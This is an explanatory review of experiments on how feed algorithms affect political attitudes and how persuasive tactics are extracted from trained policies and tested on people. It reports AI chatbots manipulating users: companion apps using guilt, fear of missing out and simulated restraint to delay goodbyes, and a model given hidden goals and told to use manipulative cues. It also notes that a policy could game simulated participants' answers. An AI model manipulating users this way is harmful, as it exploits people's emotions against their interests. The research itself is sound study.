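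The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants had to scroll a long way to see them. In the other, it inserted a hostile post that matched the participant's politics at a random position, then another about every 30 posts. The researchers could not search everything on X, so they took these posts from other participants' feeds. The first three days served as a baseline, and the extension altered feeds for the remaining seven.

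Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) before the study and the day after it ended. The extension also placed short surveys in the feed to record participants' reactions as they scrolled.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
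| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, surveys in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, surveys in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. In the final survey, both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. Together they are much stronger evidence, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

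Piccardi and colleagues equate the effect, two points on a 100-point scale, with about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. This comparison makes the effect sound large, partly because the national average moves slowly. The study had no later follow-up, so the change in warmth may have been temporary. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey.

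A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut. Adding such posts may affect people more than removing them, but the intervals are too wide to be sure. The researchers found no significant change in how often people used X or shared posts, but this doesn't rule out an effect on sharing. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in their control group, and the study was too small to tell whether this doubling was due to chance.

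### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments together during the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much content 23,377 people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Over three months, the share of posts from such sources averaged 36.2% in the treated group and 53.7% in the control group. They then measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. None changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 SD of zero.

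The study by Nyhan and colleagues was large enough to rule out changes of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect. They also could not measure how years of using Facebook had already affected people's views.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the platforms' usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess, reports that another experiment, which reduced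 the number of reshared posts, did not change political attitudes either.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had already used an algorithmic feed for years. X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could test what happens when people first switch to the algorithmic one (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. About 24% had been using the chronological feed before the study.

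Among those people, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Affective polarization did not change. Among people who started with the algorithm, switching it off had almost no effect on their views (0.02 SD).

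One significant result and one nonsignificant one don't by themselves prove that switching on and switching off differ. If their effects were equal and opposite, they would sum to zero. The published figures imply a sum of 0.14 SD, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.24, so the asymmetry is probably real.

Gauthier and colleagues trace it partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. After the seven weeks, a chronological feed for these people would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than one for people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees many posts from accounts they found through it.

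This explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers randomly assigned the feed each person used during the study, but participants had chosen their earlier feed themselves. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to political content for reasons the researchers did not measure. The effect also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this.

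### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an approach between a simulation and a live feed in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments.

In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the recommendations took the same side as the last video and two took the other. For others, three took the same side and one took the other. This second split was meant to exaggerate a filter bubble, in which a recommender mostly shows people more of what they have already watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on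 average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points. Attitudes towards the policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changed significantly in only two of twelve comparisons, by 0.03 and 0.05. Both changes were in a conservative direction and came from the same experiment on the minimum wage. They may not be due to chance, because that experiment had the largest sample of the three and the researchers had corrected for the number of tests.

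The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, which holds that recommenders lead people to ever more extreme material. Some participants watched videos that became steadily more extreme, and others watched videos that stayed at the same level. The two groups ended up with similar attitudes, so the increasing extremity had no detectable effect. But moderates who watched conservative videos ended up more conservative than those who watched liberal ones, so the videos could persuade people.

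These sessions can't show what months of recommendations would do. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. In that experiment, nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table gives the attitude results in standard deviations. The entries for warmth towards the other party and the YouTube policy scale are rough because they use assumed SDs of 20 points and 0.25.

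| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | People | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 727 | 0.11 SD warmer to other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 23% more hostile posts | 7 days | 529 | 0.12 SD colder to other party |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | 23,377 | Seven of eight within 0.03 SD of zero |
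| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 1,206 | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | 3,759 | 0.02 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, first three studies | Slanted recommendations | 23 minutes | 6,044 | None in ten of twelve tests; 0.12 and 0.20 SD in the others |

Neither duration nor sample size explains the pattern. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week, while the Facebook experiment found none after three months, even though it was by far the largest and could have detected much smaller effects than those found on X.

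The difference between the interventions probably matters more. Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by who had shared them, and most of those posts were not political. Only about 7% of the typical Facebook user's feed was political. Their intervention removed 51 posts a day from like-minded sources but reduced the number of uncivil posts by only about one a day. Participants in the X experiment had much more political feeds, and Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by their content. Their averages imply that people in the reduced group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the gap between these reductions is large enough to make the results compatible.

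The feed people had before the experiment also matters. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta experiments found no change in attitudes because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, and removing it left those connections in place. This explanation fits the chronological-feed experiments well, but it is still a conjecture about Facebook and Instagram. Testing it would require users of those platforms who have never had an algorithmic feed.

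The experiments also measured different attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views of recent events, such as the war in Ukraine, but not in feelings about the parties. Many people have held those feelings for years, and seven weeks of a somewhat different mix of posts may not be enough to change them. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the parties, using posts selected for their hostility.

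### One person's feed or everyone's

The simulated networks and the field experiments also differ in the share of users whose feed changed. Törnberg and colleagues changed the feed for all 500 of their simulated users. On X and Facebook, the participants were scattered among many millions of other users, so almost everyone who wrote the posts they saw was still using the ordinary feed.

A feed that applies to everyone also changes what people write. If a bridging feed rewards posts that both parties like, people who want an audience have a reason to write such posts. Their readers may then become friendlier and write differently themselves. An experiment on scattered individuals measures only how each reader responds to a different selection of posts.

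A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new feed makes each reader d points warmer towards the other party, and each point of warmth changes what people post enough to make others k points warmer. If k is between −1 and 1, the total effect is

d + kd + k²d + … = d ÷ (1 − k)

If d is 2 points and k is 0.5, the total is 4 points. If people instead react against the new tone and k is −0.5, the total is about 1.3 points. None of these field experiments measured k, so their results could understate or overstate what would happen if a platform changed its feed for everyone.

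Piccardi and colleagues say their browser extension can't test such effects. To test them, researchers would need to change the feeds of entire groups whose members mostly read one another, and leave other groups' feeds unchanged. A platform could do this with communities that have few links between them. The number of groups would matter more than the number of people, which makes such an experiment expensive.

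### Which predictions survived?

The retained effect can't be calculated for any of these predictions because the simulations and the field experiments measured different outcomes, but the direction of the results can still be compared.

The best-supported prediction is that showing people more posts from the other political side does little to change what they engage with. On Facebook, the share of posts from sources with opposing politics rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, but people became less likely to engage with each such post they saw and more likely to engage with each like-minded post that remained. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users behaved much the same way.

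The evidence on chronological feeds is mixed. The simulation predicted that they would spread attention more evenly, and posts in X's chronological feed did have fewer likes on average than posts in the algorithmic one (2,781 against 13,212). The simulation also predicted that extreme users would gain influence without an algorithm, but on X, posts by political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed. This is evidence against that prediction, although activists are not necessarily extreme. Törnberg and colleagues' prediction that ranking by engagement increases hostility has some support from Facebook, where people saw less uncivil content after switching to a chronological feed.

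None of these experiments tested the feed that had the most striking results in simulation, a bridging feed based on likes from the opposing party. Piccardi and colleagues came closest by demoting hostile posts. Their results make it more plausible that a less hostile feed would improve feelings between the parties, but they don't show that people would talk to each other more.

There is partial evidence for the preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues simulated. People who switched to X's algorithm moved towards the views it promoted and used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed. We would expect both results if the recommender were making its users easier to please, but they would also occur if the algorithm favoured conservative posts for some other reason and some of those posts were persuasive. In the simulation, the long-run recommender had an advantage because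 people's choices became more predictable, but the experiment doesn't show whether that happened on X.

The central claim, that a recommender trained for long-run engagement shifts preferences more than one trained for immediate engagement, has had no comparable test. A platform could run one by training both kinds on the same data and assigning them to users at random for several months. It could then return everyone to the same feed and check whether users who had been given the long-run recommender still favoured the content that was easiest for it to supply.

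## How is a single tactic taken from a learned policy and tested by itself?

To test a single tactic, researchers must first find it in the records of a policy and then separate it from everything else the policy does. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a persuasive policy trained on simulated users and then tried the tactic on people. One team has done something close with a policy for sharing money. Two other teams have tested manipulative tactics taken from theory or from commercial apps. In both cases, how often a chatbot used a tactic was a poor predictor of how well it worked.

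### Finding a tactic in the record

Researchers start by running the frozen policy many times and saving what it does, such as the messages a chatbot sends or the rewards it gives in a game. They then label each message or action using a fixed list of moves. Liu and colleagues labelled their trained persuader's messages for five moves: open questions about the listener's concerns, evidence, details of a plan, requests for a commitment, and statements that left the choice to the listener. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question. These questions then became rarer, while plan details and requests for a commitment were most common in the middle of the conversation.

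A fixed list includes only the moves that researchers thought of. They can instead have a program cluster similar messages, then read each cluster to see what its messages have in common. This may reveal an unexpected tactic, but the messages may share only a topic or a repeated phrase. For policies that choose actions instead of words, researchers can train a simpler program to imitate the policy and then read it, as *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) describes. The imitation may omit whatever made the original effective, so researchers need to test it separately.

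Labels are useful only if different people would apply them in the same way. A common measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two labellers disagree on 10% of messages and chance alone would make them disagree on 40%, α is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Manipulative tactics are hard to label consistently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in a chatbot's messages. The model's labels were 94.8% accurate on clear examples, but matched those of ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to include many borderline cases. In a small sample of these harder messages, agreement (α) was 0.15 between experts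 and the language model, and −0.046 between experts and ordinary raters. If labellers can't agree on whether a message appeals to guilt, an experiment on guilt appeals will depend heavily on whose definition the researchers use.

### From a transcript to two messages

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to book free home energy checks by having it talk to simulated householders. In one transcript, a householder says she will think about it. The chatbot replies that appointments are running out, that the check costs nothing and that her neighbours have saved money, and she books. Labellers label the reply as using urgency, and they find urgency in many other successful conversations.

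The reply also contains a fact about the price and a comparison with the neighbours, either of which could have persuaded her. To test urgency alone, the researchers drop the neighbours and write two messages:

- **Urgent:** "The check is free and takes 40 minutes. There are twelve appointments left this week. Book now, before you miss your chance."
- **Neutral:** "The check is free and takes 40 minutes. There are twelve appointments left this week. Book one whenever it suits you best."

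Both messages have 22 words and give the same facts. If only the urgent message mentioned the twelve appointments, its readers might book sooner simply because they knew places were limited. Tone is harder to match, but the researchers can ask a separate group to rate both messages for friendliness and clarity. The researchers can then rewrite the messages until the ratings are similar.

The neutral message may itself be persuasive, because it emphasises that the choice belongs to the householder, which is one of the five moves on Liu and colleagues' list. A third group could receive only the first two sentences, which would show whether urgency raises bookings or the neutral ending lowers them. Testing several wordings of each version would also help, because otherwise the result may apply only to one sentence.

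The researchers then recruit real householders, wait until each one hesitates, as the woman in the transcript did, and randomly assign that person to the urgent or the neutral message. If 33% of the urgent group and 28% of the neutral group book, the estimated effect of urgency at that moment is five percentage points.

### Why a frequent tactic may not be the cause

A policy may use a tactic often because its training rewarded the tactic directly. Liu and colleagues say that their persuader learned to ask questions before arguing without being explicitly told about the phases of a conversation. However, their prompt told every persuader to "diagnose first", and during training a language-model judge gave higher scores for asking open questions before arguing. They acknowledge that success in their tests partly measures how well a persuader follows the prompt's advice. Its frequent questions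 are therefore weak evidence that asking questions persuades even simulated listeners, let alone people.

The topic of a conversation can also create a misleading association between a tactic and success. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that persuaders' use of content strategies varied strongly with the question discussed, while their use of social strategies and deception barely did. Suppose 80% of listeners agree with a chatbot on an easy topic and 20% on a hard one, whatever it says. The chatbot cites evidence in 90 of 100 conversations on the easy topic and in 10 of 100 on the hard one. Conversations with evidence then succeed 74% of the time and those without it 26%, even though the evidence has no effect.

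The listener's reactions can also influence which tactic the chatbot uses. It may ask for a commitment only after the listener has begun to agree, which makes the request look effective. If it appeals to fear when a listener resists, those appeals will look counterproductive.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can check whether the tactic contributed to the policy's success in simulation. Each time the policy is about to use the tactic, they can randomly block or allow it, and then compare the simulated outcomes. If blocking it makes no difference, the tactic probably wasn't the reason for the success in simulation. It might still work on people, since simulated users can be less responsive than people to some kinds of influence.

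### Tactics that work only together

Some tactics work only because of what comes next. The trustee that Dezfouli and colleagues trained repaid investors generously at first so that it could keep more of their money later. An experiment that tested only the early generosity would show that it loses the trustee money.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that conversations can work this way too. Before training, their persuader already asked questions, and the simulated listener increasingly reported that the persuader understood its concerns. But the listener did not become open to the proposal, and the persuader offered far fewer concrete plans than it did after training. The researchers also trained a version rewarded only for improving the listener's attitude, not for obtaining a decision. It won conditional agreement in 37.5% of scenarios but full agreement in only 19.2%, compared with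 52.5% for the version rewarded for both.

The order of moves may also matter. McKee and colleagues trained a planner to recommend links between players, and it was at first conciliatory towards defectors. These were players who benefited from others' contributions without making their own. The planner sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations to connect with cooperative players in each of the first four rounds, and 0.9 in each of the last four. As the game went on, it also became more protective of cooperative players, more often advising that links between them and defectors be cut. A planner that was conciliatory throughout, or protective throughout, would be using a different strategy.

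A factorial experiment, which tests tactics both separately and together, can detect this dependence. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks about their concerns, one that offers a detailed plan, one that does both, or one that does neither. If success rates are q for the question alone, p for the plan alone, b for both and n for neither, the extra effect of the combination is

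b − q − p + n

Suppose 20% of participants agree when given neither tactic, 20% when given only the question, 24% when given only the plan and 36% when given both. Combining the tactics adds 36 − 20 − 24 + 20 = 12 points beyond their separate effects. A test of the question alone would have found no effect, although adding it to the plan raised agreement from 24% to 36%. A fifth group could receive the plan before the question to test whether the order matters.

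### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). They took their eight cues from an earlier theoretical classification and consultations with experts, not from a policy trained on simulated users. Besides guilt and fear, the cues were maligning an outside group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the listener's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency.

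The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative cues. In the non-explicit steering condition, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to use the cues, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read static information cards, which also favoured one side.

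Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or cards. They could then act on that view with bonus money by donating it to a campaign, investing it in the strategy they had chosen, or giving up some of it for a trial of a food supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end. The percentages below come from the published counts, combined across countries. "Changed sides" covers people who initially leaned against the assigned position. "Strengthened view" covers those who were neutral or already favoured it, and means moving at least halfway to the end of the scale.

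| Subject and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
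| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the non-explicit version strengthened the views of fewer people than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews from other users. A fourth outcome was whether people made a commitment that cost no money. The chatbot raised the share of people who signed a policy petition from 34% to about 40% but did not significantly increase requests for professional advice about investments or supplements.

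Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations because they had checked their labelling method only on that subject. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two. The share of people who changed sides was three or four percentage points higher with explicit steering, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points lower to 10 points higher. More than tripling the share of replies with cues therefore had no clear benefit, but the data are compatible with a moderate one.

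In health, by contrast, explicit steering changed significantly more minds than non-explicit steering. The cues may explain this, but participants also rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more knowledgeable (3.3 against 2.8 on a five-point scale), so its instructions may have changed much more than the number of cues.

The researchers also compared policy conversations with and without particular cues. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it had maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. The researchers didn't randomly assign these cues, so the comparison doesn't show which of them work. For example, the chatbot may have used appeals to fear with people who were already resisting. To isolate the effect of an appeal to fear, the researchers would have needed two conditions with the same arguments,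 only one of which included the appeal.

Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, but fewer of them strengthened their views. This shows that a change in behaviour need not accompany a change in stated belief. The comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they aren't evidence that Indian participants were easier to manipulate.

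When Akbulut and colleagues had the chatbot talk to simulated participants about policy, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies with explicit steering and 22.3% with non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with people. They attribute the difference to how simulated and real participants behave, but they also allowed harsher instructions in the simulations than would have been acceptable with people. Either way, counting tactics in simulated transcripts could give a misleading picture of what a chatbot does with real users.

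### Emotional appeals from companion chatbots

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, came closer to isolating single tactics. They studied how companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps.

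On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics, with agreement scores of at least 0.91 for every app. They devised the categories together, so outsiders might agree less. The users in this audit were simulated, but nobody had trained the companions on them for the study. The audit doesn't show how the companies behind these commercial products developed the tactics.

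The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a companion named Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or a reply modelled on the apps' replies. After that, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
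|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Jessie needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Jessie demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| The user will miss something | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Jessie physically restrains the user | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |

All five tactics significantly increased the time people stayed and the number of messages they sent. The two tactics the apps used most had the smallest effects. The tactic with by far the largest effect was only the fourth most common, so a researcher who picked a tactic to study by its frequency would have missed it.

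The winning reply told users, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". It had exactly as many words as the neutral goodbye but, unlike the neutral goodbye, left the conversation open. Some people may have answered just because the chatbot had something left to say. A control that also invited an answer, such as a question about when to talk next, would help separate the effect of fear of missing out from the ordinary habit of replying. De Freitas and colleagues also used only one wording for each tactic.

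De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75.4% of these users restated their intention to leave and 42.8% responded politely, so the extra messages don't mean that people wanted to stay. People who saw the winning reply reported more curiosity, but differences in enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. This is strong evidence that a single message can delay someone's departure, but not that it makes them like the companion more.

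A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the winning reply depended on the length of the conversation before it. Half of the participants talked to Jessie for 5 minutes before saying goodbye, and half for 15. The reply worked about equally well in both groups, though neither had the months of contact that some users have with a companion.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell and the chatbot's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the restraint, 70 after the plea of need and 43 after the promise of one more thing. The promise's rating was not significantly different from the neutral reply's, although people rated the promise as more manipulative. The promise was the most effective tactic but one of the least likely to drive users away, so a company that watched only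 for complaints or cancellations could easily overlook it.

### A learned rule tested on people

Research on sharing a common resource has come closest to isolating one feature of a learned policy and testing it on people. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of their study, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) extracted a simple rule from a policy trained on simulated players. In each round, the policy divided a pool of up to 200 units among four people, and the pool gained 1.4 units for each unit they returned.

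The researchers began with a family of simple rules that gave player i

w × R ÷ 4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ ÷ C

where R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what the player returned in the last round, C is what all four returned, and w sets how equal the shares are. With w at 1, everyone gets the same. With w at 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned, so anyone who returns nothing is shut out for good.

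The trained policy did better than any fixed value of w that the researchers tried. It shared more equally when the pool was large, and when it excluded players who returned nothing, the exclusion usually lasted only about one to five rounds. To confirm that the policy was responding to the pool's size, the researchers gave it false information about that size in simulated games, and its offers changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in the game records, because they changed only one input.

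They then replaced the fixed w with

w = (R ÷ 200)ᵏ

and tried many values of k on the simulated players. The best was about 22. With that value, w is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so the rule shares equally only when the pool is almost full. It contains no separate instruction about exclusion, but it produced similarly short exclusions, because players who had been shut out received a share again once the pool refilled. Two behaviours that a labeller might have listed as separate tactics could therefore come from one rule.

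In new groups of people, players ended up with significantly more in total under the rule than under proportional sharing, and about as much as under the trained policy. The two rules differ only in whether w depends on the pool, so comparing them tests that feature alone. In a later experiment with 80 groups per condition, a retrained policy produced somewhat more than the rule, but the rule divided the gains more equally and players preferred it. Koster and colleagues had explained to players how the simple rules worked, which may account for some of that preference.

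*Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly used reinforcement learning to derive a short tip for a task, gave it to human participants and found that it improved their performance. Participants knew they were receiving advice and did not follow it blindly, so the study tested a decision aid, not covert influence. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also extracted simple sharing rules from a trained policy, but tested them only in simulation.

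Liu and colleagues' results suggest a four-group experiment on persuasion. One group would hear a request with a question about their concerns, one with a detailed plan, one with both, and one with neither. The request could be harmless, and comparing the groups would show whether either tactic persuades people by itself or whether they need to hear both.

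## Do simulated and real participants react alike to the same messages?

Experiments like that one would cost far less if simulated participants could stand in for people. The most direct test is to give the same messages, or the same chatbot, to both. In studies that have done this, simulated participants have usually responded in the same direction as people, but more strongly. They are less consistent at showing which message works best. Language models have predicted the relative effects of treatments in US survey experiments about as well as human forecasters, but they are poor at judging whether a particular argument changed someone's mind.

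### Conversations about climate change

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared three groups of about 1,200 participants: American adults, language-model characters with those adults' profiles (what they call simulated participants), and language-model characters with invented profiles (synthetic participants).

Everyone read a fixed text about climate change and plastic, talked to a chatbot that asked about their lives, or talked to one that did not. The conversations lasted up to five rounds. Each text or chatbot used one of four strategies: asking participants to imagine their future selves, appealing to their moral values, recommending specific actions, or letting the language model choose its own approach.

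Participants rated their belief in climate change from 0 to 100 before and after the text or chat. After adjusting for their starting ratings, simulated participants ended 7.5 points above people, and synthetic participants 11.1 points above. These figures combine all three formats, including the fixed text, so they show how much more the simulated and synthetic participants' beliefs shifted, not how much the chatbots added. The gap was similar for climate policy support, which rose after the impersonal chat by 1.4 points among people, 5.0 among simulated participants and 10.1 among synthetic ones.

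Among human participants, the choice of format or strategy made almost no difference. The personal chat about future selves slightly raised environmental intentions, and the impersonal chat slightly raised sustainable consumption scores. Both results were only just significant, and chance could easily have produced them, since the study tested nine outcomes across several conditions.

After a few minutes of reading or chatting, simulated participants also reported using less single-use plastic, with their answers falling by about one point on a five-point scale. Human participants' answers barely changed. Nobody's habits can have changed in that time, so the simulated participants were probably giving the answer that the conversation seemed to call for. A policy trained on them could raise its score by drawing out such answers without changing what anyone does.

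Across the four strategies, the correlation between synthetic and human results was −0.89 for climate belief, −0.91 for policy support and −0.97 for reported behaviour. Taken literally, the strategies that worked best on synthetic participants worked worst on people. But four strategies are very few for a correlation, and only the one for reported behaviour was statistically significant. The strategies' effects on people also differed so little that the study can't establish which worked best.

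Doudkin and colleagues chose these strategies partly by simulation, testing seven on 15,000 synthetic participants and keeping the four that did best. The three they dropped included scientific information, which resembles the approach that worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations. Human participants never saw the rejected strategies, so the study can't show whether one of them would have worked better on people.

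### Ranking tactics and estimating their size

A simulator can be good at ranking tactics and bad at estimating their effects, or the reverse. Suppose four tactics raise agreement by the following numbers of points:

| Tactic | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Expert endorsement | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Detailed plan | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Relevant facts | 6 | 18 | 1 |
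| Average | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Simulator A triples every effect, so only a third of each simulated effect is retained in humans, but its estimates have a correlation of 1 with the human results. Simulator B gets the average effect exactly right but reverses the order of the messages, with a correlation of −0.93. A's estimates are wrong by 6 points on average and B's by 3, so a developer who checked only the size of the errors would prefer B.

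That would be a mistake if the aim were to choose a tactic. A developer using A would pick the facts and get 6 points instead of the expected 18, while one using B would pick the personal story and get 1 instead of 5. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Tripling every score doesn't change which tactic scores highest, so a policy trained on A would still learn to use the facts, while one trained on B would learn to tell stories.

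A's exaggeration matters when the size of the effect decides whether to act. If the facts were worth the expense only above 10 points, relying on A would lead to a campaign that loses money. Real simulators also rarely exaggerate every tactic equally, which can make the ranking wrong too. If A multiplied the effect of the personal story by 20 instead of 3, the story would wrongly come first. The simulated residents in DiPS may have produced the wrong ranking, whereas the UserArena simulators mainly got the size wrong.

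### Forecasting survey experiments

The best evidence that language models can rank treatments comes from short survey experiments. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), a team led by Ashwini Ashokkumar collected 70 such experiments in the US, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans and predicted each effect from the difference in answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of human participants.

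The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, which makes it less likely that the model was simply reproducing known results. It was lower in 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though still comparable to that of pooled experts. The predictions also systematically exaggerated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, puts the exaggeration at a factor of about two, which corresponds to a retained effect of about 0.5. Bickley also reports that the team tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. A model that refuses to write harmful messages may still be able to pick the most effective ones from a list.

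How well a simulation ranks effects can depend heavily on the model. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.07 for GPT-3.5's and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey experiment on how accurate people think information is, but the models differed in the size of the effects and in how the effects varied with other factors.

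Language models also reproduce the effects of single factors more reliably than the interactions between them, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer*, a study of chatbots that conduct interviews, describes work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 took part in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A simulation may therefore miss tactics that work only in combination.

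Asking a model to predict an effect is different from having it play the participants. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), researchers ran four experiments on simulated participants and asked the language model to predict the 12 effects. It got the direction right in 10 cases, but its predictions were on average 13.2 times the effects in the simulation, or 5.3 times with the largest overestimate removed. No people took part, so these results show only how well the model predicted a simulation.

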